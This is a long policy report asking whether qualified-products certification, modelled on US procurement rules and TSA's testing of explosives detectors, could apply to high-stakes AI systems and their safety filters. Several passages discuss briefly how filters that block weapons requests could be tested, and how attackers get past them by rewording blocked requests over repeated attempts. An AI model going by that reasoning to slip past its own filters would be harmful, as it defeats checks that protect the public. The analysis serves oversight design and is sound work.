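# Could Qualified-Products Certification Work for High-Stakes AI Systems?

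## What a qualified products list is and what a passed test proves

A qualified products list (QPL) is an official list of products that have passed specified tests, so a government may buy them or let others use them for a given purpose. The US armed forces keep such lists for items such as lubricants and electrical connectors. Explosives detectors at US airports go through a fuller version of the same process, with secret test material and a separate approval for each software version. Could a government list AI models, or parts of them, the same way?

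A qualified products list lets a buyer without a laboratory look up a product and know that someone competent has tested it. This is harder to do for a general-purpose AI model than for a single-purpose product like a bomb detector, because the model has no fixed use and its developer may update it every few weeks or months.

In this report, an AI system is high-stakes if its failure or misuse could kill people or do damage on a comparable scale. Examples include software that reads medical scans and a model that can explain how to make a weapon. Some of these systems are frontier AI models, which are general-purpose models at or near the highest level of capability at the time. A safety component is a separable part of an AI system whose job is to prevent harm, such as a filter that blocks requests for help with weapons. Like a bomb detector, the filter screens a stream of mostly harmless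 items and raises an alarm on a few, so it resembles one much more closely than a whole model does.

### The American procurement rules

The Federal Acquisition Regulation (2024), the common rulebook for US federal purchasing, defines a qualification requirement as a test or other demonstration of quality that a supplier must complete before the government awards a contract. A qualified products list (QPL) is the list of products that have met every such requirement. The regulation's *Subpart 9.2* (2026) sets out the procedure, implementing separate statutes for defence and civilian purchases.

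Qualification generally happens "in advance and independently of any specific acquisition action". In first article testing, by contrast, an agency signs a contract and then tests the first unit to see whether the contractor can deliver what it promised. Under *Part 9* (2026), the Department of Energy's version of the rules on contractor qualification, officials normally skip first article testing when a qualified products list already covers the product.

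Agencies must keep the list open to new suppliers. Before imposing a new qualification requirement, an agency must announce it, justify it in writing, estimate what testing will cost suppliers, and limit the requirement to what is necessary for its purpose. If the agency expects fewer than two manufacturers to compete, it must keep advertising for others. Suppliers pay for their own tests, with an exception for some small firms, and an outside laboratory may do the testing only if it does not stand to gain from a shortage of qualified suppliers. An unlisted supplier can still bid if it convinces the contracting officer, the official who runs the purchase, that its product will meet the standard before the award date.

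Some of these protections make it harder to keep tests secret. An agency must give suppliers all the requirements on request, and must give a supplier that fails "specific reasons". These rules are fair, but they mean that a supplier learns something about the test each time it fails, and could learn a lot if it fails often enough. An agency could limit this by disclosing the required performance but keeping the test items secret.

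Being on the list means less than it sounds in an advertisement. Under Subpart 9.2, agencies must tell readers that the list is not an endorsement and that the agency may amend it without notice. Every unit the supplier delivers must still meet the specification. Agencies must also re-examine a product when its maker has changed the design, material or processing enough to make the earlier result "questionable". The regulation doesn't define how much change is enough, so someone has to judge.

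The Defense Department's rules on qualification, SD-6, let a changed product stay on the list for a limited time while a laboratory retests it. A listing can therefore mean that the current product passed, or that an earlier version passed and the laboratory is still testing the new one. This seems sensible for a connector whose maker has switched alloys. But if a product keeps changing before each retest is finished, the grace period might never end, and the laboratory would always be reporting on versions no longer in use.

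Section 9.207 gives ten grounds on which a product may lose its place on the list. Three concern poor performance: a delivery falls short of the requirement, a supplier resubmits rejected items without fixing them, or a contract is otherwise performed unsatisfactorily. Five concern the maker, who may have stopped production, moved or sold the plant without requesting a re-evaluation, broken a condition of listing (for example, through improper advertising), asked to be removed, or been placed on the government's register of excluded companies. The other two arise when the agency changes the requirement itself. An agency may act on any of these grounds without advance warning, but it must then promptly notify those affected and give specific reasons.

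Many of the grounds for removal in section 9.207 depend on someone noticing that a product has gone wrong. An inspector can measure a crate of bolts, but real bombs are so rare that an airport detector could deteriorate for years without missing one, so nobody would complain. AI filters have a related problem, because the answer to a dangerous request that slips through looks ordinary in the logs. For such products, these grounds are of little use unless someone keeps testing after the sale.

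The government is rewriting the whole regulation, but this part has barely changed. The Department of Energy text, which follows the rewrite, keeps the open list, the triggers for re-examination and all ten grounds for removal, mostly in shorter sentences. Formal proposed rules came out on 18 September 2026, with comments due by 19 October, according to the law firm Wiley Rein's *FAR Council Issues Second Round of FAR Overhaul Proposed Rules* (2026). The officials in charge gave no date for the final rules.

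### Products, companies and activities

Proposals to "certify AI" often fail to distinguish between approving a product and approving a company. A QPL covers a product, while an audit covers a company. Procurement law also requires a modest check of the company. Under the Department of Energy text, an official must find a contractor "responsible" before any award, considering its finances, past performance, integrity, and controls such as quality assurance and safety programmes. Outside reviews of AI developers cover similar matters in more depth. Neither a product approval nor a company review can replace the other, because how well a company is run doesn't determine whether a particular product is good.

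The regulation also has an intermediate form, the qualified manufacturers list, which names manufacturers whose products have passed the tests. It may be useful for products that change faster than a laboratory can test them.

Licensing restricts who may carry out an activity. A state that licenses nuclear power stations forbids anyone to run one without permission, whoever buys the electricity. A QPL by itself restricts only what an agency buys, and the maker of an unlisted product can still sell it to everyone else. Most AI users are not federal agencies, so a QPL would not affect most uses of AI unless another law made listing a condition of sale or operation.

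A listed product can also be a component of a larger item that has no list of its own. If a component has its own qualification requirement, Subpart 9.2 requires the contracting officer to identify it in the call for bids, and the component must qualify before the award. A listed filter inside an unlisted AI model would fit this pattern without any new legal concept.

### What the numbers support

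Testers describe a detector by two rates. The probability of detection is the share of real threats that set off an alarm, and the probability of false alarm is the share of harmless items that do. Neither rate means much without the other, because a machine that alarms on everything has perfect detection. Many detectors have an adjustable threshold, and making the machine more sensitive raises both rates, so a test result applies only to the machine and setting tested. When threats are rare, nearly all alarms are false. If a detector with 95% detection and 5% false alarms screened a million bags, one of which held a bomb, it would raise about 50,000 alarms and still have a 5% chance of missing the bomb.

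Suppose the detection standard, the document that sets what a detector must find and how often, requires at least 95% detection. Testers present *n* real threats in independent trials, and the detector catches every one. If its true detection rate is *p*, the probability of this result is *p*ⁿ. A detector with a true rate of exactly 95% catches every threat in 58 trials with probability 0.051 and in 59 trials with probability 0.048. So 59 is the smallest number of trials at which a detector with a true rate of 95% or lower has less than a 5% chance of catching every threat. This is what testers mean when they report "at least 95% detection" at 95% confidence.

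If the testers allow one miss, they have to add the chance of exactly one failure, and the condition becomes 0.95ⁿ + *n* × 0.05 × 0.95ⁿ⁻¹ ≤ 0.05. The smallest *n* that satisfies it is 93. The extra trials buy something, as the chances of passing each test show:

| True detection rate | 59 trials, no miss allowed | 93 trials, one miss allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.2% | 0.06% |
| 95% | 4.8% | 5.0% |
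| 99% | 55% | 76% |
| 99.9% | 94% | 99.6% |

A detector that catches 99% of threats, far better than the standard requires, fails the shorter test almost half the time, so vendors have a fair reason to want a second attempt. But repeated attempts make a pass much weaker evidence for anyone who doesn't know how many failures came before it. A detector that catches exactly 95% of threats has about a 5% chance of passing a single test. If its maker can keep resubmitting the same machine, it has about an even chance of passing at least once in 14 attempts.

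The 95% confidence limits how often the test passes a detector that falls short of the standard. It is not the probability that a listed detector meets the standard, because that also depends on what share of the detectors submitted for testing fall short.

To support a claim that failures occur in fewer than *f* of all cases, at the same confidence, a clean run needs about 3/*f* trials. Showing that a failure is rarer than one in a million therefore takes about three million clean trials. A laboratory with one machine, running one trial a minute day and night, would need nearly six years. Software, including AI, can run three million trials in an afternoon, but somebody still has to produce three million test cases that differ from one another in ways that matter, and then judge the outputs correctly.

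All these figures assume independent trials. If testers scan ten bags six times each and the machine gives the same result every time it scans a given bag, they have ten trials' worth of evidence, not sixty. Ten trials without a miss support a detection rate of only about 74%. Similarly, testing a filter on sixty rewordings of one dangerous request might provide no more evidence than testing it on the original alone.

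### When an adversary chooses the threat

A clean run of 59 is evidence only about threats drawn the same way as the test items. This restriction hardly matters for bolts, because the tested and delivered bolts come off the same production line and don't change in response to the inspection. But people who build bombs, or who want a model's help building one, will present whatever they think the detector is worst at catching.

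Suppose a test set has 59 items, two of which contain an unusual explosive. A detector that catches all the common items but only half of the unusual ones passes one time in four. Its average detection rate over the set is above 98%, yet an attacker who knows about the weakness and uses the unusual explosive has a 50% chance of getting through. If the set omits an explosive altogether, a detector that never catches that explosive but catches everything else passes every time. A defender needs to know the lowest detection rate among the threats an attacker could actually make, and an average over test items is a poor measure of it.

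Testers can respond by requiring a detector to pass on each type of threat separately. With ten types, that means 590 trials without a miss, which is feasible, and a detector below the required standard on any one type then has less than a 5% chance of passing. This works only to the extent that testers can list the types. Chemistry and the size of a bag limit the possible explosive threats to some extent, but there is no comparable limit on the ways to word a dangerous request, and it is hard to see how anyone would know that a list of them was complete.

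Repeated attempts seem to be a bigger problem for AI filters than for airport checkpoints, because a person whose request is blocked can often rephrase it a minute later, while a person who sets off a checkpoint alarm is unlikely to get a second try. If a filter blocks 95% of attempts and each attempt is independent of the last, an attacker has a better-than-even chance of getting through at least once in 14 tries, and a 95% chance in 59. A detection rate that is acceptable for luggage could therefore be close to useless for a chatbot, unless the operator also notices repeated attempts and cuts the person off.

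Keeping the test items secret helps, because a vendor cannot tune a product to items it has never seen, and an attacker cannot learn what the testers left out. But a pass still does not cover threats that nobody tested, and it applies to the next version only if there is further reason to think the two versions behave alike.

Any scheme for listing products, whether detectors, aircraft or AI systems, has to settle four matters. The first is whether it lists a company's product line or one configuration, meaning a particular combination of hardware, software version, accessories and operating instructions. The second is how the product is tested, who tests it, and how much the vendor knows about the test beforehand. The third is what happens when the product changes, and who decides whether the change is big enough to need a retest. The fourth is how a product comes off the list, and what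 happens to the units already in use.

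## How the United States certifies explosives detectors

Congress passed the Aviation Security Improvement Act in 1990, two years after a bomb destroyed Pan Am flight 103 over Lockerbie, Scotland. Under the Act, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which then oversaw airport security, could not require airlines to buy or install explosives detectors until it had certified, from test results, that the equipment worked. According to the National Research Council's *Configuration Management and Performance Verification of Explosives-Detection Systems* (1998), a certified detector had to find the amounts and types of explosive that an attacker would probably use against an airliner, and do so "under realistic air carrier operating conditions". The FAA also had to consult outside scientists about the tests.

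Airlines could still install uncertified detectors, and in 1996 Congress told the FAA to deploy some itself as a temporary measure. Certification mattered to manufacturers because it allowed the FAA to make airlines buy their machines.

The FAA issued its criteria in 1993 and classified the details. The criteria covered the types and amounts of explosive, the detection and false-alarm rates, and the number of bags a machine had to screen per hour. For each model, the FAA tested one machine at its technical centre in Atlantic City, New Jersey, with a standard set of bags. The bags looked alike and had similar contents, but some also held explosives, which the machine had to find without an operator's help. In 1994 the FAA certified its first machine, InVision's CTX-5000, a computed tomography (CT) scanner that combines X-ray images from many angles to reconstruct the inside of a bag.

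Every later copy of the tested machine counted as certified, so the FAA needed a way to ensure that the copies performed like the original. AI developers would mostly avoid this problem, because copies of a program are identical.

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, Congress created the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) and gave it until the end of 2002 to screen all checked bags for explosives. TSA took over the FAA's role in certification. The Atlantic City laboratory, now the Transportation Security Laboratory, belongs to another branch of the Department of Homeland Security, so the agency that buys the machines doesn't run the laboratory that tests them. The laboratory also has a possible conflict of interest, because it helps companies develop detectors and later judges the results. Susan Hallowell's *Transportation Security Laboratory*, a presentation from her time as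 the laboratory's director, lists some safeguards: a test director's office separate from the research staff, test protocols from a National Academy of Sciences panel, and an independent third party to oversee the tests.

### How TSA writes a detection standard

TSA has a separate detection standard for each type of machine and revises it when a new threat appears. *Aviation Security* (2019), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, describes how TSA revises a standard for a new homemade explosive. By 2019, TSA had ranked more than 300 explosives that an attacker might use against aircraft.

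Government scientists begin by estimating the material's properties on a computer. They may also detonate some of it and compare the blast with that of a known explosive such as C-4 to find the smallest amount that could endanger an aircraft. A homemade explosive has no fixed recipe, so they choose a range of mixtures to study, leaving out any that wouldn't detonate or that an attacker would lack the skill to make. Then they prepare and scan samples. The Transportation Security Laboratory verifies the data and passes them to Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory.

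Livermore uses the data to draw a "region of responsibility", the area where samples of the explosive fall on a graph of density against effective atomic number (roughly, the average atomic number of the elements in a material). A scanner can estimate both quantities from how a material absorbs X-rays. Manufacturers write software that raises an alarm when a scanner finds enough material whose values fall inside the region.

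Harmless things fall inside the region too. Human remains, for example, contain enough phosphorus and calcium to resemble some explosives, according to Aviation Security International (2012), a trade magazine whose editor toured the government's test sites. A larger region covers more recipes but also means more harmless bags are stopped. TSA sets the final boundary after discussing Livermore's draft with the other scientists. It then writes the standard, which generally gives the minimum mass and range of densities that a machine must detect, the required probability of detection and the maximum probability of a false alarm.

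The map helps with threats that nobody has tested. If an attacker invents a new recipe whose density and effective atomic number fall inside the region, a scanner should catch it. It is hard to think of two measurements that would separate dangerous chatbot requests from safe ones in the same way.

GAO found that the scientists had followed the same testing steps for all seven materials it reviewed, but for five of them had not consistently documented important steps, such as how they prepared the samples. One assessment omitted the method of synthesis, which could affect whether a machine would detect the material. A senior TSA official ordered new blast tests on some materials because the figures in an existing standard looked more cautious than he expected, and nobody could explain where they came from, as the officials responsible had left. Secrecy probably makes such gaps harder to catch,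 because few people are allowed to read the standards.

### From the laboratory to the airport

The manufacturer of a new checked-bag scanner gets a good deal of help before the formal test. According to Aviation Security International, laboratory staff first look at the machine and tell the manufacturer whether it seems viable. They then supply samples of threat materials for tuning the machine, run a readiness test, and explain the results in detail. This preparation can take from ten days to more than two years, depending mainly on how quickly the manufacturer works.

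Readiness tests keep the laboratory from running formal tests on machines that are bound to fail. The manufacturer also learns something about the formal test from them, so they are safest if the formal test uses bags that weren't in the readiness test.

For the formal test, the manufacturer delivers the machine, sets it up, checks that it works and trains the operators. Its staff then leave, and the laboratory measures the false-alarm rate and a separate detection rate for each category of explosive. If the machine passes, TSA sends the manufacturer a certification letter. Under TSA's *Test and Evaluation Guidebook* (2019), the letter applies to the configuration the laboratory tested.

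Certification is the first of three steps. The machine next goes to the TSA Systems Integration Facility at Reagan National Airport for two weeks to two months. Staff there mostly check qualities other than explosives detection, including reliability, safety, cybersecurity and compatibility with the equipment around it. They record the machine's hardware, firmware, software, databases, manuals and settings, and note where it differs from its documents. Airport screeners operate it in some of the tests, because it has to work for people other than its designers.

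The manufacturer's staff may install the machine at the facility, train people and demonstrate particular functions. After testing begins, they return mainly for maintenance, and TSA staff watch to make sure they do only the required work. The testers also hide sensitive test items from visitors, including vendors.

The last step is a trial in working airports, with ordinary screeners and passengers' bags. Testers can insert test threats and report the results in a classified appendix. TSA's evaluators then combine the evidence from all three steps, usually at a 90% confidence level. They record whether a machine met each requirement with or without statistical confidence, which a list showing only a pass would not show. For example, a machine that finds 19 out of 20 test threats has a measured detection rate of 95%. But a machine with a true rate of 80% would do at least as well about 7%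 of the time, so the evaluators would record a 95% requirement as met without statistical confidence.

When a machine completes the process, TSA adds it to its qualified products list and can then award the manufacturer a contract. TSA tests the machines again after production and after installation, but these tests don't show whether a machine will still detect explosives years later.

Certification requirements vary with the type of detector. TSA's *Criteria for Certification of Explosives Trace Detection Systems* (2002) covered machines that detect explosive residue on baggage. A trace detector had to process more than 4,000 bags at an airport before the laboratory would test it, and at least 1,000 passenger bags afterwards. TSA would certify only complete systems, not individual components, perhaps because a good sensor with poor software, or the reverse, makes a poor detector. Under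 a similar rule, an AI filter could not be certified separately from the model it protects.

Manufacturers of trace detectors had to pay all the costs of testing, including the laboratory's. The integration facility charged manufacturers nothing in 2012, according to Aviation Security International, but TSA worried about becoming a free extension of their research departments. Free testing makes it easier for small companies to apply, but gives companies less reason to make sure their products are ready.

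### Why it takes years

Developing, certifying, testing and deploying the machines took two to seven years for the standards that GAO examined. Under the same new standard, one manufacturer's trace detectors took four years to reach airports and another's took seven.

Much of this time has little to do with testing. TSA approved a standard for body scanners in January 2012, began to deploy scanners that met it in October 2014, and finished in September 2017. An AI developer can send an update to all its users within hours, so it would avoid most of the three years that deployment took. However, if testing took two months, the developer could replace the version being tested before the test was finished.

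By August 2019, no manufacturer had met either of two body-scanner standards that TSA had approved in 2016. All of TSA's fully deployed machines met standards from 2012 or earlier, and the bottled-liquid scanners met one from 2006. TSA officials told GAO that they would keep writing standards without regard to what existing machines could do, so that manufacturers would know what to aim for.

This seems better than lowering the standard until somebody passes. But a listed machine may have met a standard that is several years behind the threat, so a buyer needs to know which standard it met.

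### What TSA keeps secret and what vendors get

TSA classifies its detection standards because a bomber who knew just the minimum mass a detector must catch would know how much explosive might get past it. But manufacturers can't design a detector without knowing what it has to detect, so TSA shares much of this information with them under restrictions.

Under the 2002 criteria for trace detectors, a prospective vendor could obtain the full certification plan if its staff had security clearances and a need to know. Others with a need to know could get a version without the classified parts if they were allowed to see "sensitive security information", which is unclassified material that the government restricts because its release could harm transport security. TSA (2026) still has similar rules for companies that want to sell air cargo scanners. Employees who handle the restricted information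 must pass a security threat assessment and sign non-disclosure agreements, and each company must make a senior official responsible for protecting it.

Foreign manufacturers have had a harder time getting certified. Aviation Security International reported in 2012 that the United States could not share some classified data even with trusted governments, and that many manufacturers did not know the detection standards. Those manufacturers have to rely heavily on samples and feedback from the laboratory.

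Manufacturers need the samples because a scanner only measures the properties of a material, and they have to program its software to flag the measurements that indicate an explosive. Without the region of responsibility or samples to scan, a manufacturer would have to guess which measurements those are, since few companies could safely make hundreds of homemade explosives to find out. For the same reason, TSA offered makers of trace detectors up to 100 sample test items, which they could use to set the alarm threshold and try ways of collecting residue.

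So a cleared manufacturer knows roughly what the test covers but doesn't see the items in it. An AI filter could be tested similarly. Its developer would need a description of the requests it must block and some examples, while the testers would withhold others.

The public can learn which models TSA has listed, but not how much explosive they can detect or how often they miss it.

### The air cargo list

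TSA buys the scanners that screen passengers' bags, but airlines and other cargo screeners buy their own. TSA's security rules require them to choose from its Air Cargo Screening Technology List, so unlike an ordinary qualified products list, this one binds private companies.

The list covers X-ray machines, trace detectors, metal detectors, CT scanners and monitors that detect a hidden person's breath. TSA (2025) lists each device by part number and says that a model with a different part number or software version is not qualified. The approved software versions appear only in a restricted edition, so someone with the public edition can check a machine's part number but cannot tell whether it runs the software version that TSA tested.

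TSA divides the list into three sections. It lists a CT scanner as "approved" once the scanner has passed a laboratory test, a review of the manufacturer's data and a factory audit. Companies may then use the scanner, but they buy it at their own risk, because TSA will remove it from the list if it doesn't pass a field trial within 36 months. A scanner that passes the trial becomes "qualified". TSA's *Cargo Programs* explains that the third section, "grandfathered", is for equipment that may no longer be good enough against current threats. Owners can keep using this equipment until a set date, which gives them time to replace it. For certain configurations of two Rapiscan X-ray machines, that date is the end of 2041.

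The approved section lets companies use new equipment years before TSA has finished testing it. Defense Daily's *TSA Seeks White Papers for Air Cargo Screening Qualification*, a report on an older round of applications, put laboratory testing at nine to twelve months and field testing at about a year. CT scanners have taken much longer. TSA approved Smiths Detection's HI-SCAN 10080 XCT on 19 January 2022. Its 36-month deadline was January 2025, but TSA extended it to October 2025 and then to February 2026. On 5 June 2026, nearly four and a half years after the first approval, the British trade association ADS posted *Smiths Detection’s HI-SCAN 10080 XCT achieves TSA ACSTL Qualified status*, which announced the scanner's promotion to qualified.

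Rapiscan's RTT110, another CT scanner, also overran its deadline. TSA (2021) listed it in the approved section in February 2021, and it did not qualify until April 2024, at least 37 months after it was first approved. In September 2025, the RTT110 and the Smiths scanner were the only CT scanners on the list. If TSA had enforced the deadline against Smiths, cargo companies would have had only one supplier left, which may be why it didn't. A provisional approval is hard to withdraw once people depend on the product, and a popular AI model would have far more users than a cargo scanner.

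### A field trial without explosives

According to the Smiths announcement, qualified status reflects proven performance under real-world conditions. An earlier TSA trial gives some reason for caution about what that involves. GAO's *Air Cargo Security* (2021) examined the trial, which ran a CT scanner at a UPS depot in Louisville, Kentucky, from January 2020 to April 2021. The scanner handled 1,000 to 4,000 parcels a day. TSA recorded how fast it worked, how many parcels it cleared and how often it broke down, but did not measure how often it detected explosives.

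TSA could not use live explosives in a working depot, so it relied on a test kit from the scanner's manufacturer. The kit checks the quality of the scanner's images and shows a green, yellow or red light. Specialists at the Transportation Security Laboratory and the National Institute of Standards and Technology told GAO that image checks can replace tests with explosives, but only if the checks have been shown to closely track the scanner's ability to detect threats. The checks must also detect the various ways a scanner can deteriorate, and they need numerical limits.

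TSA had not established any of this for the kit, which ran only two of the eight tests in the national standard for image quality. TSA also didn't collect the measurements behind the coloured lights. Its officials believed the laboratory had certified the kit, but laboratory officials told GAO they don't certify such kits. In effect, TSA was relying on the manufacturer's judgement that its scanner still worked.

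The trial was more informative about false alarms, because a depot handles many harmless parcels. The false-alarm rate varied from half to twice the required figure. TSA officials did not consider this variation significant, but GAO objected that the trial plan had set no thresholds for judging such results.

The Department of Homeland Security accepted GAO's recommendations, so TSA may have tested the Smiths scanner more thoroughly. But detection is hard to measure directly in a working depot. AI filters are easier to test this way, because a tester can send a dangerous request to a system in normal use without putting bystanders at risk.

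### Outside testers

TSA does most of its testing itself. In 2013 it introduced third-party testing to save time and staff, but GAO's *TSA Acquisitions* (2020) found that TSA had used it only five times. In three cases, TSA sent vendors that had failed its tests to an outside tester, with varying results. In the other two, outside testers helped TSA check that machines already installed at airports were working properly.

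TSA officials and industry representatives gave several reasons for the low numbers. Vendors had to pay the outside testers and could still have to go through much the same test again, because TSA had been reluctant to accept the results in place of its own.

The TSA guidebook has a procedure for using test data from outside sources. Before the tests, TSA's evaluators review the plan and rate the source as low, medium or high risk, based on factors such as the tester's staff, facilities and test items. They won't use data from a high-risk source. After the tests, they check whether the tester followed the plan and used the right configuration. This is a sensible way to decide whom to trust, but the evaluators need nearly as much expertise as they would to run the tests themselves.

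TSA told GAO that it hoped to use outside testers more, and it has begun to require them for new systems that fail its tests. TSA had told Congress that the policy would help attract new suppliers and encourage innovation, but GAO found no link between the policy and either outcome. Seven years after introducing the policy, TSA had no measure of whether the policy made testing faster.

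## Retesting and change control once scanners are in airports

The laboratory certifies a design by testing one machine, but airports use later copies, which are then repaired and upgraded. According to GAO, US airports had 1,658 checked-bag scanners, 5,855 trace detectors and 1,619 bottled-liquid scanners in September 2018.

In 1995, a year after certifying its first scanner, the FAA asked the National Research Council how to make sure that the scanners built later kept performing like the one it had tested. The council's panel found many ways they might not. Production varies a little from one unit to the next. A supplier stops making a part, and the manufacturer has to substitute another. Technicians replace modules at the airport, move the machine or install new software, and components wear out.

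### Controlling changes

The panel's plan, published in 1998, began with a detailed record of the certified machine, called the baseline. The manufacturer would divide the machine into parts, such as the X-ray source, the detector and each software module, then number each part and document what it was and did. The panel wanted manufacturers to fix the baseline before the certification test and keep to it during the two or three weeks the test took.

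The manufacturer would grade each later change by its extent and by how much the altered part mattered to detection. *Tools for Ensuring Operational Performance*, a chapter of a National Academies Press report, gives the example that a change to a scanner's X-ray detector needs a more thorough review than a change to the colour of its cabinet. It suggests three classes. Class 1 changes are likely to affect performance, Class 2 changes might affect some aspects of it, and Class 3 changes probably won't affect it.

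For a Class 1 change, the manufacturer would have to agree with the FAA and the airlines on both the change and the retest. A board with members from all three would consider the proposal. If they disagreed, the FAA would decide, and it could require the manufacturer to have the machine certified again. The manufacturer could make Class 2 and Class 3 changes without asking anyone, but would have to keep the test results for auditors.

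Letting the manufacturer choose the class is probably the weakest part of this plan. A Class 1 label means delay, so a manufacturer has a reason to prefer Class 2, and the FAA would not hear about a Class 2 change in advance even though it might affect detection. The panel relied on outside auditors to review these choices, but the altered machines could already be in airports by the time of the review.

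The auditors would also compare machines with the documented baseline and check that companies followed their own procedures for changes. The panel wanted audits based on ISO 9000, a family of international quality-management standards, to cover manufacturers, airlines, maintenance companies and the FAA itself. It warned that these audits can show that a manufacturer follows its procedures, but not that the procedures produce a scanner good enough to certify.

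Software needed extra care because a vendor can change it easily, even remotely, and the airport or the regulator may not notice. The National Research Council panel wanted every modified version to carry a number that traced it back to the certified one. It also proposed a cheap way to retest software. The FAA would save the scans from the certification test, along with the original machine's decision on each bag. It could run new software on the same scans and compare the decisions. Manufacturers would never see these scans, but they could have a second set, made from different bags, for their own tests.

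Testing updates on stored data would suit AI filters well. Stored scans can't reveal hardware faults in a scanner, but a filter is only software, so a tester could run each update on stored requests. The tester would have to replace the requests from time to time to keep them secret.

### Seven levels of testing

The panel also proposed seven levels of testing, using three kinds of test object. Some bags would contain real explosives, which would come closest to the threat. Others would contain simulants, safe materials that resemble explosives on a particular type of scanner. Testers would use "test articles" to measure a single property, such as image sharpness.

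| Level | Purpose | Who tests, and where | Test objects | How often |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precertification | See whether a design is ready for the formal test | Manufacturer, at its own site | Test articles | Once |
| Certification | See whether the design meets the standard | FAA, at its technical centre | Bags with real explosives | Once |
| Baseline | Measure the performance of an uncertified design | FAA, at its technical centre | Bags with real explosives | Once |
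| Qualification | Check that a new unit works properly before shipping | FAA and manufacturer, at the factory | Bags with simulants, test articles | Once per unit |
| Verification | Check that an installed unit still performs as required | FAA, at the airport | Bags with simulants | Occasionally, at set intervals |
| Monitoring | Look for changes in critical properties | Airline, at the airport | Test articles | Frequently, at set intervals |
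| Self-diagnosis | Check voltages, currents and other internal readings | The machine's own software, at the airport | None | Continuously |

"Qualification" here means a factory test of one unit, a much narrower meaning than TSA's. Where "once" appears in the table, the panel allowed repeats until the machine passed.

Tests become easier to run but less informative as they move away from real explosives. An airline can read a voltage without disturbing anyone, but it learns little about detection unless someone has already worked out how the two are related. The panel therefore wanted the FAA to measure each scanner's critical properties during certification, and perhaps to test it with the simulants as well. Later results from airports could then be compared with those of a machine known to detect real explosives.

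A reading outside the normal range would prompt a test with simulants. If a unit failed and nobody could find or fix the cause, the FAA would take it out of service. If several units of the same version failed in this way, the whole version would lose its certification. The panel suggested that an airport might run diagnostic tests daily, hide simulants in luggage monthly and test with explosives yearly.

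### Why the panel wanted both

The panel argued that change control cannot replace retesting, because no manufacturer can control every detail that matters or predict how every change will affect detection. Perfect control would in theory make retesting unnecessary, since identical machines perform identically. Certification is of limited help in predicting the effect of a change, because it tests the machine as a whole and reveals little about how much each part contributes. Several small changes may also be harmful in combination even if each is harmless alone.

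Retesting can miss problems because a few simulants cannot represent every explosive that a scanner must find, and a change may introduce a fault that the existing tests were not designed to catch.

Small tests also often miss moderate declines. Suppose inspectors put 20 simulants through a scanner each month and investigate if it misses four or more. If the scanner detects 95% of them on average, they will investigate without cause in fewer than 2% of months. But if its detection rate falls to 85%, they will notice in only about one month in three. With good records of changes, inspectors could test a machine more heavily after someone replaced an important part.

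Change control works best when people can tell in advance which changes matter. Repainting a scanner's cabinet is an easy case. It is hard to think of an equivalent for an AI model, because retraining it for one purpose can alter its behaviour elsewhere. Most retraining would therefore probably belong in Class 1.

### Machines that no longer met the standard

Two decades after the panel reported, TSA still had no regular test of whether installed machines met their detection standards. It certified machines before deployment and then relied on calibration, in many cases daily. A screener calibrates a checked-bag scanner by running a kit of items with various densities through it and checking that they appear correctly on the monitor. GAO concluded in 2019 that a scanner could pass this check after losing some of its ability to detect explosives. In the panel's terms, TSA had a form of monitoring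 but no verification. TSA officials told GAO that nothing required them to make sure installed machines still met the standard.

In *TSA* (2015), a statement to Congress, Department of Homeland Security (DHS) inspector general John Roth said his office had examined checked-bag screening in 2014. The office found that TSA could not independently assess whether its installed scanners were working to the correct standard, and had no process for finding out why equipment failed a test.

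In 2015 and 2016, DHS took some trace detectors and bottled-liquid scanners out of airports and tested them at the Transportation Security Laboratory. The sample included units from each manufacturer and from different airports. The laboratory tested the trace detectors with explosives chosen to cover the range they were supposed to detect, and the liquid scanners with various liquids and bottles.

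Some units of both types failed because they missed certain explosives too often, raised too many false alarms, or both. One trace detector had a probability of detection "much lower than required". GAO did not publish how many units were tested or how many failed, so these results can't be used to estimate how many of the roughly 7,500 such machines in airports had the same problem.

TSA officials blamed poor maintenance. This is plausible because the inspector general's office had reported in May 2015 that TSA did not properly manage its maintenance programme. According to Roth, the office wanted TSA to verify that routine maintenance had been done and to include penalties for missed work in future contracts. If maintenance was the cause, the certified designs may have been fine, and removing them from the list would have been the wrong remedy.

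TSA told GAO that it had since tightened its maintenance controls, but without more tests it couldn't know how much they had helped. Its officials also argued that if one layer of airport security fails, the others can still catch a threat.

### Testing without live explosives

TSA's main defence was that nobody can safely test with live explosives in an airport. Its officials said they could move small machines to a laboratory fairly easily, but not large ones such as body scanners. GAO accepted that testing with live explosives in airports would be too dangerous, but thought TSA could find other measures. It recommended that TSA develop and carry out a process for checking installed machines, and DHS agreed.

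The difficulty is real for large machines, but it doesn't explain why TSA had no regular tests for trace detectors and bottled-liquid scanners, the two types DHS had just shown it could take to the laboratory.

TSA decided to test the components that contribute to detection instead of measuring detection directly, citing the limitations of both explosives and simulants. Under an April 2020 policy, it would review each technology within 6 to 12 months of entering service and periodically after that, but staff could complete a periodic review by non-technical means, such as reading acquisition documents. GAO told Congress in October 2023 that TSA had finished two of the initial reviews and one periodic review by that May.

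GAO saw "notable progress", mainly because TSA had begun to use the national image-quality standard on its checked-bag scanners. It still questioned whether TSA was collecting enough test data, and it found no specific plans for measuring detection by body scanners and CT scanners. TSA had developed an image-quality kit for body scanners, based on a draft standard, but GAO did not yet know whether the kit would reveal a decline in detection. TSA officials said a shortage of resources would probably slow the reviews.

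A software update from the same period shows why detection is harder to check than false alarms. In June 2023, TSA finished installing new software on body scanners at about 340 airports. Officials expected it to detect more threats and raise fewer false alarms. They collected data at 20 airports to check whether it was working, and in early results 25% to 27% of passengers received a pat-down, compared with about 52% in 2022. This suggests that the scanners were raising fewer alarms. But a scanner that had become worse at finding explosives could also raise fewer alarms, so the figures don't show whether detection improved.

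In December 2023, TSA changed its policy so that periodic reviews must assess performance and should normally take place every two to three years. GAO then closed its recommendation to develop a process, but its recommendation to carry out that process remains open as "partially addressed". In February 2026, TSA told GAO that it had tested the image quality of body scanners in airports and had a test plan for measuring deterioration in CT scanners. GAO plans to assess the results. More than six years after GAO's original report, TSA has not yet satisfied GAO that installed machines still meet their standards.

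### When the machines pass and the checkpoint fails

DHS also runs covert tests, in which people pose as passengers and try to get forbidden items through security. The DHS Office of Inspector General (DHS OIG) carried out eight covert audits of passenger and baggage screening between 2004 and 2015. TSA told ABC News that its own testers, called Red Teams, ran tests every week.

In the best-known result, made public in 2015, investigators got mock explosives or banned weapons through checkpoints in 67 out of 70 attempts, according to HSToday, a homeland security news site. The sample is small, but if checkpoints had been stopping 12% of such attempts, they would have had only about a 2.5% chance of stopping three or fewer.

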